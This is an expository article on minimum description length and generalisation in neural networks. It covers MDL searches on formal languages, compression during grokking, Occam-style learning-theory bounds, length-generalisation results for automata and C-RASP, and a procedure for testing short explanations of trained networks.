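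### Searches that start from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages, including two meant to look more natural. These are Arithmetic, which consists of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy-English, which has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs chase dogs". For each language, the researchers had a network that gives exactly the right probability to every next symbol. They put one copy of it in the starting population of a genetic search that used 500 training strings, then checked which network the search chose at the end.

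The table shows how far each chosen network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum. A dagger marks a network that gave zero probability to some valid continuation. The researchers replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid infinite losses. The networks in the last column had no penalty, but could be at most three times as long as the correct network.

| Language | Correct network (bits) | MDL network (bits) | Gap, MDL | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, no penalty |
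|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2%† | 11.4%† | 13.0%† |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%† | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5%† | 10.7%† | 15.1%† |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1%† | 21.3%† | 12.5%† |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0%† | 1.4%† | 7.0%† |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0%† | 12.6%† | 21.0%† | 39.4%† |

MDL came closest to the optimum in every language. It did so again when the researchers fixed the architecture and searched only over the weights, although the differences were tiny for the two simplest languages. In a third experiment, they started with correct networks for three of the languages and trained them by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty. All of them moved away from the correct solution. For Dyck-1, the gap to the optimum grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

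The searches began with a correct network, so these results show that MDL is better at keeping a good solution but don't show that it can find one. The published settings list only one random seed and one set of training strings for each language, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### When the shorter network was worse

In Dyck-2, the search had a correct network available and replaced it with a worse one. Adding up the two parts of the code shows why:

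| Dyck-2 network | Network bits | Data bits | Total | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct network | 579 | 2,121.53 | 2,700.53 | 0.0% |
| Chosen with the architecture free to change | 327 | 2,130.28 | 2,457.28 | 2.0% |
| Chosen with the architecture fixed | 490 | 2,121.53 | 2,611.53 | 0.0% |

The network that generalised worse was 252 bits shorter and lengthened the encoding of the data by only 8.75 bits. It was therefore the right choice under the MDL principle, and the search worked as intended. Fixing the architecture removed the gap by preventing the search from choosing this network. The resulting network had a worse MDL score but generalised better.

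In Toy-English, the chosen network was 456 bits shorter than the correct one and fitted the training strings slightly better, but it assigned zero probability to a valid continuation. Without the researchers' correction, its test loss would be infinite. With the correction, each zero adds about 33 bits. If such zeros account for the whole 2.0% gap, they occur about once in 370 strings. A random sample of 500 strings would then have about a 26% chance of containing none, in which case the search could not detect the error. Fixing the architecture removed the zeros here too and reduced the gap to 0.8%.

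The tests contain only strings of up to 10 symbols for both Dyck languages, 20 for Toy-English and 40 for Arithmetic. Dyck strings of up to 10 symbols can nest at most five deep, so a network could score perfectly without being able to handle deeper nesting. The grammar's probabilities imply that about 4.5% of Dyck-2 strings are longer than 10 symbols, and that these account for about 38% of the bits needed to describe a typical sample. Because the tests leave out longer strings, a network can also beat the "optimum", as the Arithmetic network did, by giving extra probability to short strings at the expense of longer ones.

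### Why rare cases drop out

These failures follow from the way the two-part code weighs a correction. Suppose that a refinement to a network takes k extra bits to write down. It helps only in a certain kind of case, which makes up a fraction p of the samples, and it saves s bits each time. In n samples the case should appear about n × p times, so the refinement shortens the total only if

n × p × s > k

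Suppose, for example, that a network predicts whether a randomly chosen year is a leap year. The rule "every fourth year" is wrong for 3 years in every 400, a frequency of p = 0.0075, because years such as 1900 that are divisible by 100 but not by 400 are not leap years.

A network that uses only the simple rule has the lowest loss if it gives every multiple of 4 a 97% chance of being a leap year. Its loss is then 5.06 bits on each exception and 0.044 bits on each ordinary leap year, and there are about 32 ordinary leap years for every exception. The full rule removes both losses, so s is 5.06 + 32.3 × 0.044, or about 6.5 bits.

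If the exception takes 40 bits to write down, its value depends on the size of the sample:

| Years in the sample | Expected exceptions | Bits saved | Bits added | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.75 | 24 | 40 | Simple rule |
| 2,000 | 15 | 97 | 40 | Full rule |

Including the exception shortens the total description only when the data cover more than about 820 years. With fewer years, the MDL principle favours a network that is right for 99.25% of years but wrong for three quarters of those that end in 00. These figures are averages, and an unusual sample could change the result.

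For Dyck-2, the same calculation gives a difference of k = 252 bits between the two networks. The correct network saved 8.75 bits on 500 training strings, or 0.0175 bits per string, so at that rate it would need about 14,400 strings to become the better choice. It saved more on the test strings, about 0.046 bits each, and at that rate it would need about 5,400.

An earlier experiment fits this estimate. Lan and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 Dyck-2 strings. Their hand-built correct network had a total of 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the search found, so the correct network scored better but the search did not find it. With Abudy and colleagues' 500 strings, an incorrect network scored better than the correct one.

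Under MDL, the saving from a refinement, n × p × s, grows with n, so enough data will eventually justify any refinement that helps, provided the case it covers appears in the data. If p is zero, the refinement saves nothing however large the sample, and the network's behaviour in that case depends on whichever rule is shorter. The shorter rule for aⁿbⁿ was also right for unseen lengths, but a sample of leap years taken only from 1901 to 2099 would contain no exceptions, and the shorter rule would be wrong in 2100.

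### Short networks and ordinary training

Most networks that people want to explain are trained by gradient descent, which does not minimise description length directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the MDL score that gradient descent can optimise. They tested it on transformers using the parity task, which is to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s.

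| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The general solution scores far better, as its weights take less than a thousandth of the bits. But training from random weights did not find it, even with description length as the objective. Shaw and colleagues saw the same problem in a much smaller network on an even simpler task. The existence of a short general solution is therefore not evidence that training has found it.

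Grokking provides some evidence that ordinary training can move towards shorter networks. In grokking, a network learns its training examples long before it gets new ones right, as Nanda and colleagues' modulo-113 network did. A natural explanation is that memorising many examples takes a longer description than stating a rule. At 6.8 bits per answer, a list of that network's 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and it grows with every new example. A rule for addition stays the same length, so any pressure towards shorter descriptions should eventually favour the rule.

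In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) estimated how many different linear functions a network effectively uses during training. They changed one input into another along a straight line and checked whether the output also changed in a straight line. If it did, the two inputs probably share a linear function. The estimated number of functions fell steadily after the networks had memorised the training examples and before they generalised.

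In one task, however, the complexity estimate rose again after the networks had generalised, from about 15 to about 20, and then fell. The networks compared two five-digit binary numbers and marked the digits that differed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks switched between treating "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" as the same case, which gives three cases per digit, and treating them separately, which gives four. They did not check this inside the networks. If they are right, the networks temporarily moved from one general solution to a more complex one.

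In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and measured how far their weights could be compressed. At each stage of training, they rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss much. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed file grew while the networks memorised and shrank as they generalised.

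The networks became simpler and generalised when training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights, or the researchers' own method, which also adds noise and penalises complicated matrices. Without either method, the networks stayed complex and never generalised. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fall in complexity alone, because the researchers changed the training method and saw generalisation change with it. But both methods affect more than description length, so the comparison doesn't show that a shorter description caused the networks to generalise.

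The result also depends on how well the researchers compress the weights. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights, the file size barely changed during training. When they only rounded the weights before compressing them, they missed the fall in file size for the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. Even their best size estimates were too large to guarantee anything about test accuracy.

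Later work supports the link but has not settled the cause. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports that several measures of complexity fall together when transformers generalise. It presents compression as a hypothesis about the mechanism and does not claim to prove how gradient descent works.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measures the delay between memorising and generalising in simple layered networks. The delay was roughly proportional to D⁻²·⁰⁴ × H⁻⁰·²⁷, where D is the fraction of possible examples used for training and H is the width of the network. Using 41% more data halved the delay, which fits the idea that extra data makes memorising more demanding. Doubling the width shortened the delay by only about 17%, though this estimate comes from just three widths. It is not yet known whether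 an MDL argument can predict when networks switch from memorising to generalising.

### From many networks to one

The largest comparison comes from image recognition. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and estimated how much information each had absorbed from its training data:

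1. Divide the training pictures into 40 blocks.
2. Train on the blocks so far, then add up the bits needed to encode the labels of the next block using the network's predictions. Repeat until every block has been encoded.
3. Subtract the bits that the final network needs for all the training labels.

The result is called the regret, and under certain conditions its average is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Across the 540 networks, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training and test pictures. The correlation was also above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

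A correlation of 0.92 is high, but it still leaves considerable uncertainty about any one network's gap. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, knowing a network's regret reduces the typical error in predicting its gap to about 39% of what it would otherwise be. Yang and colleagues also report a rank correlation (Kendall's) of about 0.68, so in a random pair of these networks, the one with the lower regret will have the smaller gap about 84% of the time.

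Regret is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two such networks when nothing else is known. But the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the correlation isn't evidence of how either network will handle unusual inputs. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a network that does equally badly on both sets has no gap. Regret was even negative for three of the CIFAR-100 networks, which had learned very little, although a length can't be negative.

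There is also a reason to expect a high correlation whatever role compression plays. The network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the regret partly measures how well it generalised during training. Someone who has only the finished network and a short explanation of it has no record of those predictions.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because it may capture accidents of a sample instead of stable regularities. The MDL scores in these studies cover every unit and weight, while an explanation can be short because it leaves out most of the network. For example, "(a + b) mod 113" fits the modulo-113 network's training answers equally well before and after grokking, so a researcher would have to measure the weights to detect the change.

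## What description length can guarantee

Someone who has only a finished network and a short explanation of it can still get a guarantee from the explanation's length. This guarantee covers new inputs from the same source as the old ones and allows a small error rate. Guarantees for inputs from a different source, inputs of any length, or every input without exception each need a premise that the explanation's length cannot supply.

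### New inputs from the same source

The basic result comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past examples will also fit future ones. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Occam's Razor* (1987) that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also an efficient method for learning. Kearns and Vazirani explain the counting argument behind this result in a textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*. With little change, the argument also applies to explanations of networks.

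Suppose researchers draw n inputs independently from some distribution, and an explanation of L bits gives the same output as the network on all of them. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take one explanation that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. Each random input misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε. The explanation therefore matches the network on all n inputs with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
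2. At most 2ᴸ different explanations have L bits. The probability that any of the bad ones matches on all n inputs is therefore at most 2ᴸ × e^(−εn).
3. Set this probability equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the explanation disagrees with the network on at most this fraction of the distribution:

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Step 2 covers explanations of a single length. To cover all lengths at once, researchers can use a code in which no explanation is the beginning of another, and allow each explanation of length L a risk of δ × 2⁻ᴸ. In such a code, these risks add up to at most δ. *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, gives a matching bound for any finite set of hypotheses, with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses in place of L ln 2.

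With 100,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, an explanation of 500 bits disagrees with the network on at most about 0.35% of the distribution. For 50,000 bits, the limit is about 35%. With only 100 inputs, the limit exceeds 100% for any explanation longer than 137 bits, which is about 17 characters of text.

A plain record of the sample gets no useful guarantee. Kearns and Vazirani point out that a table of the observed inputs and their yes-or-no answers always fits the sample, but nobody would expect it to predict anything. If each input has 20 bits, a table of 100,000 inputs and their answers takes 2.1 million bits, and the formula gives an error bound far above 100%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the table grows in proportion. The bound can keep improving for an explanation that grows with the sample, but only if the explanation grows more slowly than the sample.

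The bound doesn't require the shortest explanation, which is usually infeasible to find. A researcher who has a 500-bit explanation can use the bound for 500 bits even if a 300-bit explanation exists. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of all C++ programs of up to 1,000 bits. About 100,000 examples are enough to choose among them with an error margin of ten percentage points and δ = 0.01, but an exhaustive search would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

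Most explanations of real networks make some errors on the covered inputs. The formula that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use for this case starts with the observed error rate and adds

√((L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

For 500 bits and 100,000 inputs, this adds about five percentage points, compared with the 0.35% limit for an explanation that makes no errors. Writing the corrections into the explanation can give a better result. If the explanation is wrong on 100 of the sampled inputs, and identifying each of those inputs takes 20 bits, the corrected explanation takes about 2,500 bits. It makes no errors on the sample, so its limit is about 1.7%. The total length of this two-part code, the explanation plus its corrections, directly determines the guarantee.

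The derivation does not depend on how the network produces its outputs. Of the two imagined networks that add modulo 113, one stores 12,769 answers and the other computes them. If the 488-bit line of Python that fills the table matches either network on 5,000 random pairs, the bound is the same, about 6.9%. More generally, an algorithm and a lookup table whose entries follow a pattern get the same bound if their explanations are equally long.

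The bound also never reaches zero for a finite sample. If a million inputs are equally likely, a limit of 0.35% allows about 3,500 errors anywhere among them. The errors could be scattered at random or cover every input of one rare kind.

### Fixing the code before seeing the inputs

The count in step 2 has to include every explanation the researchers could have chosen, so they must fix the code before they see the sampled inputs. Otherwise they could record all 100,000 answers, invent a language in which the single bit 0 stands for that record, and claim a one-bit explanation. The formula would then give an upper bound of 0.005% on the disagreement, although the record contains no information about any other input.

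A researcher may choose among several languages after seeing the data if the list of languages was fixed beforehand, because naming one of 1,000 languages adds only 10 bits. With 100,000 inputs, these bits raise the limit by less than 0.01 percentage points. An established language such as Python is a reasonable choice, provided nobody adds a convenient function to it after seeing the answers.

The code may depend on the network, however, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled inputs. Li and colleagues use this kind of freedom in an example about DNA. A laboratory reconstructs a sequence of three billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters each, and the standard method may produce a sequence about twice as long as the true one. That result is very long when written out in full, but someone who had the true sequence could describe the result more briefly by giving the positions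 of certain fragments in that sequence. Counting possible results in this way reduces the number of fragments that the bound requires by a factor of about seven, even if nobody in the laboratory could write such a description.

The same reasoning applies to circuits. A circuit may contain millions of parameters, but if the network has 150 removable parts, 150 bits are enough to specify which ones the circuit keeps. If the circuit matched the full network on 100,000 random inputs, the limit on their rate of disagreement would be about 0.11%. This guarantee holds even if the circuit is too complicated for anyone to understand.

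If researchers finish the explanation before they draw any test inputs, there is only one candidate, so the limit is ln(1/δ)/n regardless of the explanation's length. For 100,000 inputs, that is about 0.005%. Length matters in the Occam bound only because the researchers may have chosen the explanation to fit the same inputs they use to judge it.

The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before anyone draws the inputs. Sterkenburg explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2025) that drawing a conclusion about one particular result takes a further step. One option is to reason that either the limit holds or something exceptional has happened. With δ = 0.01, that is a reasonable way to judge a single explanation, but if a hundred teams each calculate such a limit, about one of the limits could be wrong.

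### Whether the bound justifies Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that simpler hypotheses are preferable, other things being equal. Kearns and Vazirani present the theorem as a formal justification of it, "albeit in a restricted setting". Several writers have objected that the proof does not rely on simplicity.

Cosma Shalizi makes this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). The proof works because there are few short rules, he argues, and any other small set of rules would do just as well. His example starts from a numbered list of all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form

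m^(m^m)

where m is a prime no larger than the sample size n. For a sample of 100,000 there are 9,592 such primes. If one of these rules fits the whole sample, its error rate is at most 0.014%, with δ = 0.01. This is a better guarantee than a 500-bit rule gets. Yet the rules are enormous. The one for m = 7 is number 7^823,543 on the list, and simply writing down that number takes about 2.3 million bits.

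A rule is short or long only relative to a code, and the bound holds for any code that researchers fix in advance. A defender could correctly answer that these rules are short in a language that lists only them and needs 14 bits for each, but that answer concedes that shortness depends on the choice of language. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whom Sterkenburg quotes, conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

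The philosopher Daniel Herrmann took the objection further in 2020. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, summarise his argument and reply to it. Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches only the most complex hypotheses in a set. It needs as many examples as an Occam algorithm that searches the same number of hypotheses. He also argued that both algorithms rely on the extra assumption that the small set they search contains a hypothesis close enough to the right answer to fit the sample. Since nobody knows the right answer beforehand, there must be some reason to expect this.

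Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that short descriptions help with this second problem. A search can begin with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until something fits. If the right answer has any description, the search will eventually reach it. A search that begins with the most complex hypotheses may have nowhere to start, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. Shalizi agrees with much of the reply but thinks it is unfair to call the Anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. In his view they are well-defined and depend on the choice of language, just like the original Occam algorithms.

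The reply explains why a search should start with short hypotheses. But it doesn't show that short hypotheses are more likely to be true, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not think they are in general. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats random guessing on average across all possible functions. They also mention evidence that neural networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions. If that evidence holds up, a short explanation of a network would be somewhat more plausible than a long one, but the support would come from a fact about networks that experiments can check, not from the Occam bound.

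Another objection, which Sterkenburg attributes to the philosopher John Norton, is that the justification for preferring simplicity is circular. Norton holds that the preference works only where the facts of the domain happen to be simple in the chosen language. Anyone who relies on it would then be assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

Sterkenburg's own answer treats simplicity as a means to stronger guarantees. His 2023 paper with the same main title argues that a simpler set of hypotheses is better because it provides them, although prior knowledge limits how simple the set can sensibly be. The 2025 paper extends this to large, complicated sets. Before seeing any data, the learner divides the set into groups ordered by capacity, which measures how many different patterns of answers a group can fit. The learner then demands a better fit from hypotheses in later groups.

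This policy can greatly improve the guarantee if the order is good, at the risk of weakening it slightly. One of Sterkenburg's examples has 100 nested groups of increasing capacity. If the best hypothesis is already in group 25, the error term in the guarantee is a little more than half as large as it would be without the division into groups. If the best hypothesis appears only in group 100, the error term is about 2% larger than without the division. The learner therefore has a good reason for the policy without having to assume that the truth is simple.

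This argument convincingly answers the charge of circularity, but as Sterkenburg himself says, its guarantees depend on groups of hypotheses chosen in advance and on a distribution that does not change. Capacity is also a property of a group, not of the individual hypotheses in it, so even a group of three extremely complicated hypotheses has a low capacity. The argument supports a policy for choosing explanations, but it gives no reason to think that a particular explanation will hold for inputs that the distribution leaves out.

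### Inputs from a different source

The Occam bound can survive a change in the source of inputs if the change is small enough. Let w be a number such that no set of inputs is more than w times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. One such set contains all the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. If its old probability was at most ε, its new probability is at most

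w × ε

The 500-bit explanation has a limit of 0.35%. A tenfold shift raises the limit to 3.5%, and a hundredfold shift raises it to 35%. Beyond a factor of about 285, the limit exceeds 100%.

The error can grow by this much, as the network that adds numbers from 0 to 999 without ever carrying shows. If only 1% of the covered problems need a carry, the explanation "it adds" disagrees with the network on 1% of them. When the numbers are drawn evenly from the whole range, about 83% of problems need a carry, so these problems and the disagreement both become about 83 times as common.

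Ordinary inputs can produce a shift of this size. In the example of lengths in different units, fewer than 4% of random pairs differed by less than a factor of 1.6. In a new test containing only such pairs, they would be more than 25 times as likely. An explanation's limit of 0.35% on the original pairs would then rise to at least 8.8% on the new ones.

If an input had no chance of appearing in the original sample, no value of w is large enough, and the bound does not apply to that input. The bound is also nearly useless when the chance was tiny. Suppose half of the strings in a sample have one symbol, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. A string of 30 symbols then turns up about once in a billion draws, so w is about a billion for a new source that produces only strings of that length.

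Researchers often cannot calculate w, because they would have to know how likely each set of inputs is under both distributions. That is feasible for random numbers but not for ordinary English. Sterkenburg lists changes of distribution among the threats to such guarantees, even where independent sampling was a fair assumption during training.

### Inputs of any length

Another approach is to check every input up to a certain length instead of relying on probability. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how large that length must be for the simplest rule that fits those inputs to be correct on inputs of every length. Their inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and each rule accepts or rejects a string. The learner sees the correct answer for every string up to length N and returns the least complex rule that fits. If complexity is program length, this is the MDL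 principle for data without errors.

A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold already implied that such a learner eventually finds the right rule, for any set of rules that a computer program can list. But the result doesn't give the string length at which this happens. A researcher could test strings of up to 50 symbols, find a short rule that fits them all, and still not know whether 50 was enough.

Chen and colleagues define N as the smallest length for which any two different rules of complexity c or less give different answers on some string of at most N symbols. If the data include only strings shorter than N, two such rules can fit all of them, and no learner can tell which is right. Once the data include all strings of up to N symbols, only one rule of complexity c or less fits, so a learner that chooses the least complex rule that fits must return it. Choosing the least complex rule is therefore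 the best possible method by this measure.

The required length depends on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Measure of complexity | Length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Length of the description, c | No computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP programs | Largest number in the program, T | At most proportional to T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP programs | T and the number of heads, K | At most about T to a power proportional to K |

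A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and it accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The bound of 2c − 2 comes from comparing two automata with c states each. The comparison puts two of the 2c states in the same group if every string of up to k symbols gives the same answer from both.

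With k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rest. If an increase in k splits no group, no later increase will either, so each increase adds at least one group until splitting stops. There can be at most 2c groups, so splitting stops by k = 2c − 2. If the starting states of the two automata are still in the same group at that point, the automata agree on all strings.

A context-free grammar generates strings by replacing symbols according to a list of rules, and it can describe nested structures such as matched brackets. For each size of grammar, comparing strings up to some length is enough to tell apart any two grammars that generate different sets of strings, but no program can calculate an upper limit on that length. If a program could, it could also decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, by comparing them on every string up to that limit. Mathematicians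 have proved that no program can decide this, even for grammars whose rules never produce more than one replaceable symbol at a time.

Chen and colleagues show more generally that, under mild conditions on the measure of complexity, a computable bound on the length exists exactly when a program can decide whether two descriptions give the same answers. So for some kinds of rule, a researcher could know the exact size of the right rule and still be unable to work out when to stop testing.

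C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. It can express everything that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute. Chen and colleagues prove bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. A one-layer program reads a string of n symbols, k of which are 1s, and accepts it if

ak − bn − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. A two-layer program first uses K such comparisons, called heads, to check at each position whether the share of 1s so far is above some threshold. It then accepts or rejects the string according to a weighted count of how often each head was active.

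The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse transformer had roughly the one-layer form. If an open bracket is written as 1 and the threshold is 0.05, the circuit's rule is 20k − n > 0, where k is the number of open brackets and n is the length of the string. The correct rule for telling a nested list from a flat one is k − 1 > 0. The two rules agree on strings of 20 to 39 symbols with one or two open brackets, but they differ on the single-symbol string 1. The guarantee requires testing every string from the shortest upwards, so a middle range of lengths is not enough.

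These bounds for C-RASP are also hard to use as a stopping rule. They describe how the required length grows but leave out the constant factors. Chen and colleagues suspect that two layers require a length of something like Tᴷ, at least when K is not too large compared with log T. With T = 10 and K = 5, that would be roughly 100,000 symbols, and nobody can test every string of that length.

For small automata, the guarantee is practical. If c = 5, knowing which strings of up to eight symbols the automaton accepts is enough to determine what it does with every string. There are 511 such strings, counting the empty one. Suppose a network rejects all of them. The shortest explanation is "reject everything", which takes a one-state automaton. If the network behaves like some automaton with at most five states, this explanation is correct for every string, even one with a million symbols.

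An automaton with ten states can accept every string of nine or more symbols and reject all shorter ones. Nine of its states count the symbols from zero to eight, and the tenth accepts. This automaton also rejects all 511 strings in the data, so it fits them as well as "reject everything" does, but the two disagree on every longer string. Ruling out all such alternatives with ten states requires data on the 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols.

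The explanation "reject everything" is equally short and fits equally well whichever automaton the network resembles. The guarantee came from the premise that the network has at most five states. The explanation needs only one state, but this doesn't support that premise.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They consider a learner that must announce when it has found the right rule and must never announce a wrong one. This is impossible without a limit on the right rule's complexity, even if the rules accept only finitely many strings. Whatever strings the learner has seen, another such rule gives the same answers on them and accepts one more string, longer than any of them. If the learner is given a limit on complexity, the task is possible whenever a computable bound on the length exists.

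Researchers can sometimes get a limit on the number of states from the network's design, but it is usually far too large to be practical. A recurrent network whose entire memory is one 16-bit number can be in at most 65,536 states. The formula then requires testing every string of up to 131,070 symbols.

Training would rarely produce a network that counts to nine and then changes its answer, which makes the short explanation more plausible. But this argument relies on what training tends to produce, so it is not a guarantee. It also applies only to rules with an explicit cut-off, which the bracket circuit did not have.

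### Proofs over finite and infinite domains

A proof deals directly with the network, so it needs neither a distribution nor a limit on hidden complexity. If the target domain is finite, the simplest proof is to run the network on every input. For addition modulo 113 this takes 12,769 runs, which a computer can finish in moments. If all the answers are right, the network is right on the entire domain, with no δ and no remaining error rate. The same runs can prove that an explanation matches the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong.

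The proof establishes the network's outputs only for inputs in the domain, and it does not show whether the network stores those answers or computes them.

Checking every input quickly becomes impractical. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and checking them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. A researcher who understands the mechanism can sometimes cover many inputs with one argument, as in the compact proofs for small transformers. A proof takes more computation when it has more separate cases to check, so a short, accurate account of the mechanism can help. But the certainty comes from checking that account against the weights, not from its length.

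For an infinite domain, the usual tool is proof by induction. One shows that a statement holds at the start, and that if it holds after some number of steps, it also holds after the next one. The binary addition network that researchers found with an MDL search is a good example. After i steps, let A and B be the numbers formed by the digits it has read, starting from the right, S the number formed by the digits it has output, and c the carry. The statement to prove is

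A + B = S + 2ⁱc

The statement holds before the first step because everything is 0. At the next step, the network adds the digits a and b to the carry to get t. It halves t and rounds down to get the new carry c′, and outputs the digit s = t − 2c′.

The left side of the equation grows by 2ⁱ(a + b). The right side becomes S + 2ⁱs + 2ⁱ⁺¹c′, which equals S + 2ⁱt because s + 2c′ = t. This is the old right side plus 2ⁱ(a + b), so the equation still holds. After the last digits, one more pair of zeros makes the network output the remaining carry, and S is then the correct sum.

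The proof covers numbers of any length, including numbers far longer than the researchers could test. It also shows something about how the network works, because each line describes what particular units do. Without a check that the units follow these steps, the proof would apply only to the explanation.

Proofs of this kind usually assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't always provide. A network that counts symbols by adding 1 to a number in the common 32-bit floating-point format works correctly up to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to that number gives the same number again, so the count stops there. A proof for the network as it actually runs has to account for such limits, and may then cover only a finite domain instead of an infinite one.

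Induction also depends on the network repeating the same step. A recurrent network does this because it uses the same weights for each new symbol. A transformer that adds 32-bit numbers may have a separate copy of the step for each position. A proof would then have to check all 32 copies, and it would hold only up to the longest number the network can take as input.

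## How to test a short explanation beyond the inputs it covers

Researchers can't yet prove much about large networks, so they usually have to test whether a short explanation holds beyond the inputs it covers. They need to settle on the explanation before they see the results, because they could otherwise adjust it to fit almost any result.

### The steps of a test

1. State the target domain, including the format and the largest size of the inputs. Without a fixed domain, no result can count against the claim. If this step is missing, the claim tends to shrink after each failure, for example from "it adds" to "it adds numbers below 1,000".
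2. Freeze the explanation before drawing any test inputs. Write down every constant and threshold, and the parts of the network that carry out each step. Researchers who skip this can fit the explanation to the tests, and it then tends to gain a clause with every new result.
3. Turn the explanation into something that runs in place of the network, such as a program or a simplified copy of the network. A phrase like "it compares the numbers and the units" is compatible with many behaviours. If two people write programs from the same explanation and the programs disagree, the explanation is too vague to test.
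4. Compare this substitute with the network on inputs that differ from the covered ones in one named respect, such as length, depth of nesting or format. Changing one thing at a time shows which change matters. An explanation that doesn't extend will agree with the network on familiar inputs and agree less as the inputs change.
5. Use the explanation's own steps to work out where it should break, because random inputs seldom reach the weak points. Averaging predicted that the bracket-counting circuit would fail on long lists, and it did. The explanation is in trouble if the network fails somewhere else, or doesn't fail where it should.
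6. Intervene on the parts that the explanation names. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs and still react differently to damage, just as overwriting one cell of a lookup table changes only one answer. A wrong account of the mechanism shows when the output changes in a way that the steps don't imply.
7. Look for rival explanations of similar length that predict something different, since length can't decide between them. If a rival fits every result so far, the tests have not yet singled out an explanation, and the next inputs to try are those on which the two disagree.

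### Simplified copies of a bracket network

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a runnable substitute for a small transformer can be misleading on familiar inputs. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested at most 10 deep. They scored each network on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

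To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks seemed to do this much as a person might program it. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to that bracket. Attention depends on how well a vector at the current position, the query, matches a vector at each earlier position, the key.

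Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and ran the resulting networks. The first version kept only the few directions in which the query and key vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings. The second replaced each of these vectors with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. The third, "one-hot" version left the vectors unchanged and gave all the attention to the best-matching key. Unlike the other two, it did not depend on any sample of strings.

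| Test strings | Original network | Four-dimensional version | One-hot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets, with different bracket types | Always right | Nearly always gives the same prediction | Close match |
| New arrangements, no deeper than in training | Almost always right | Often gives a different prediction | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | Right about 75% of the time | Often gives a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

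A simplification can understate or overstate how general a network is. A researcher with only the four-dimensional version would wrongly conclude that the network can't handle new arrangements, while someone with only the one-hot version would overestimate how well it handles deep nesting.

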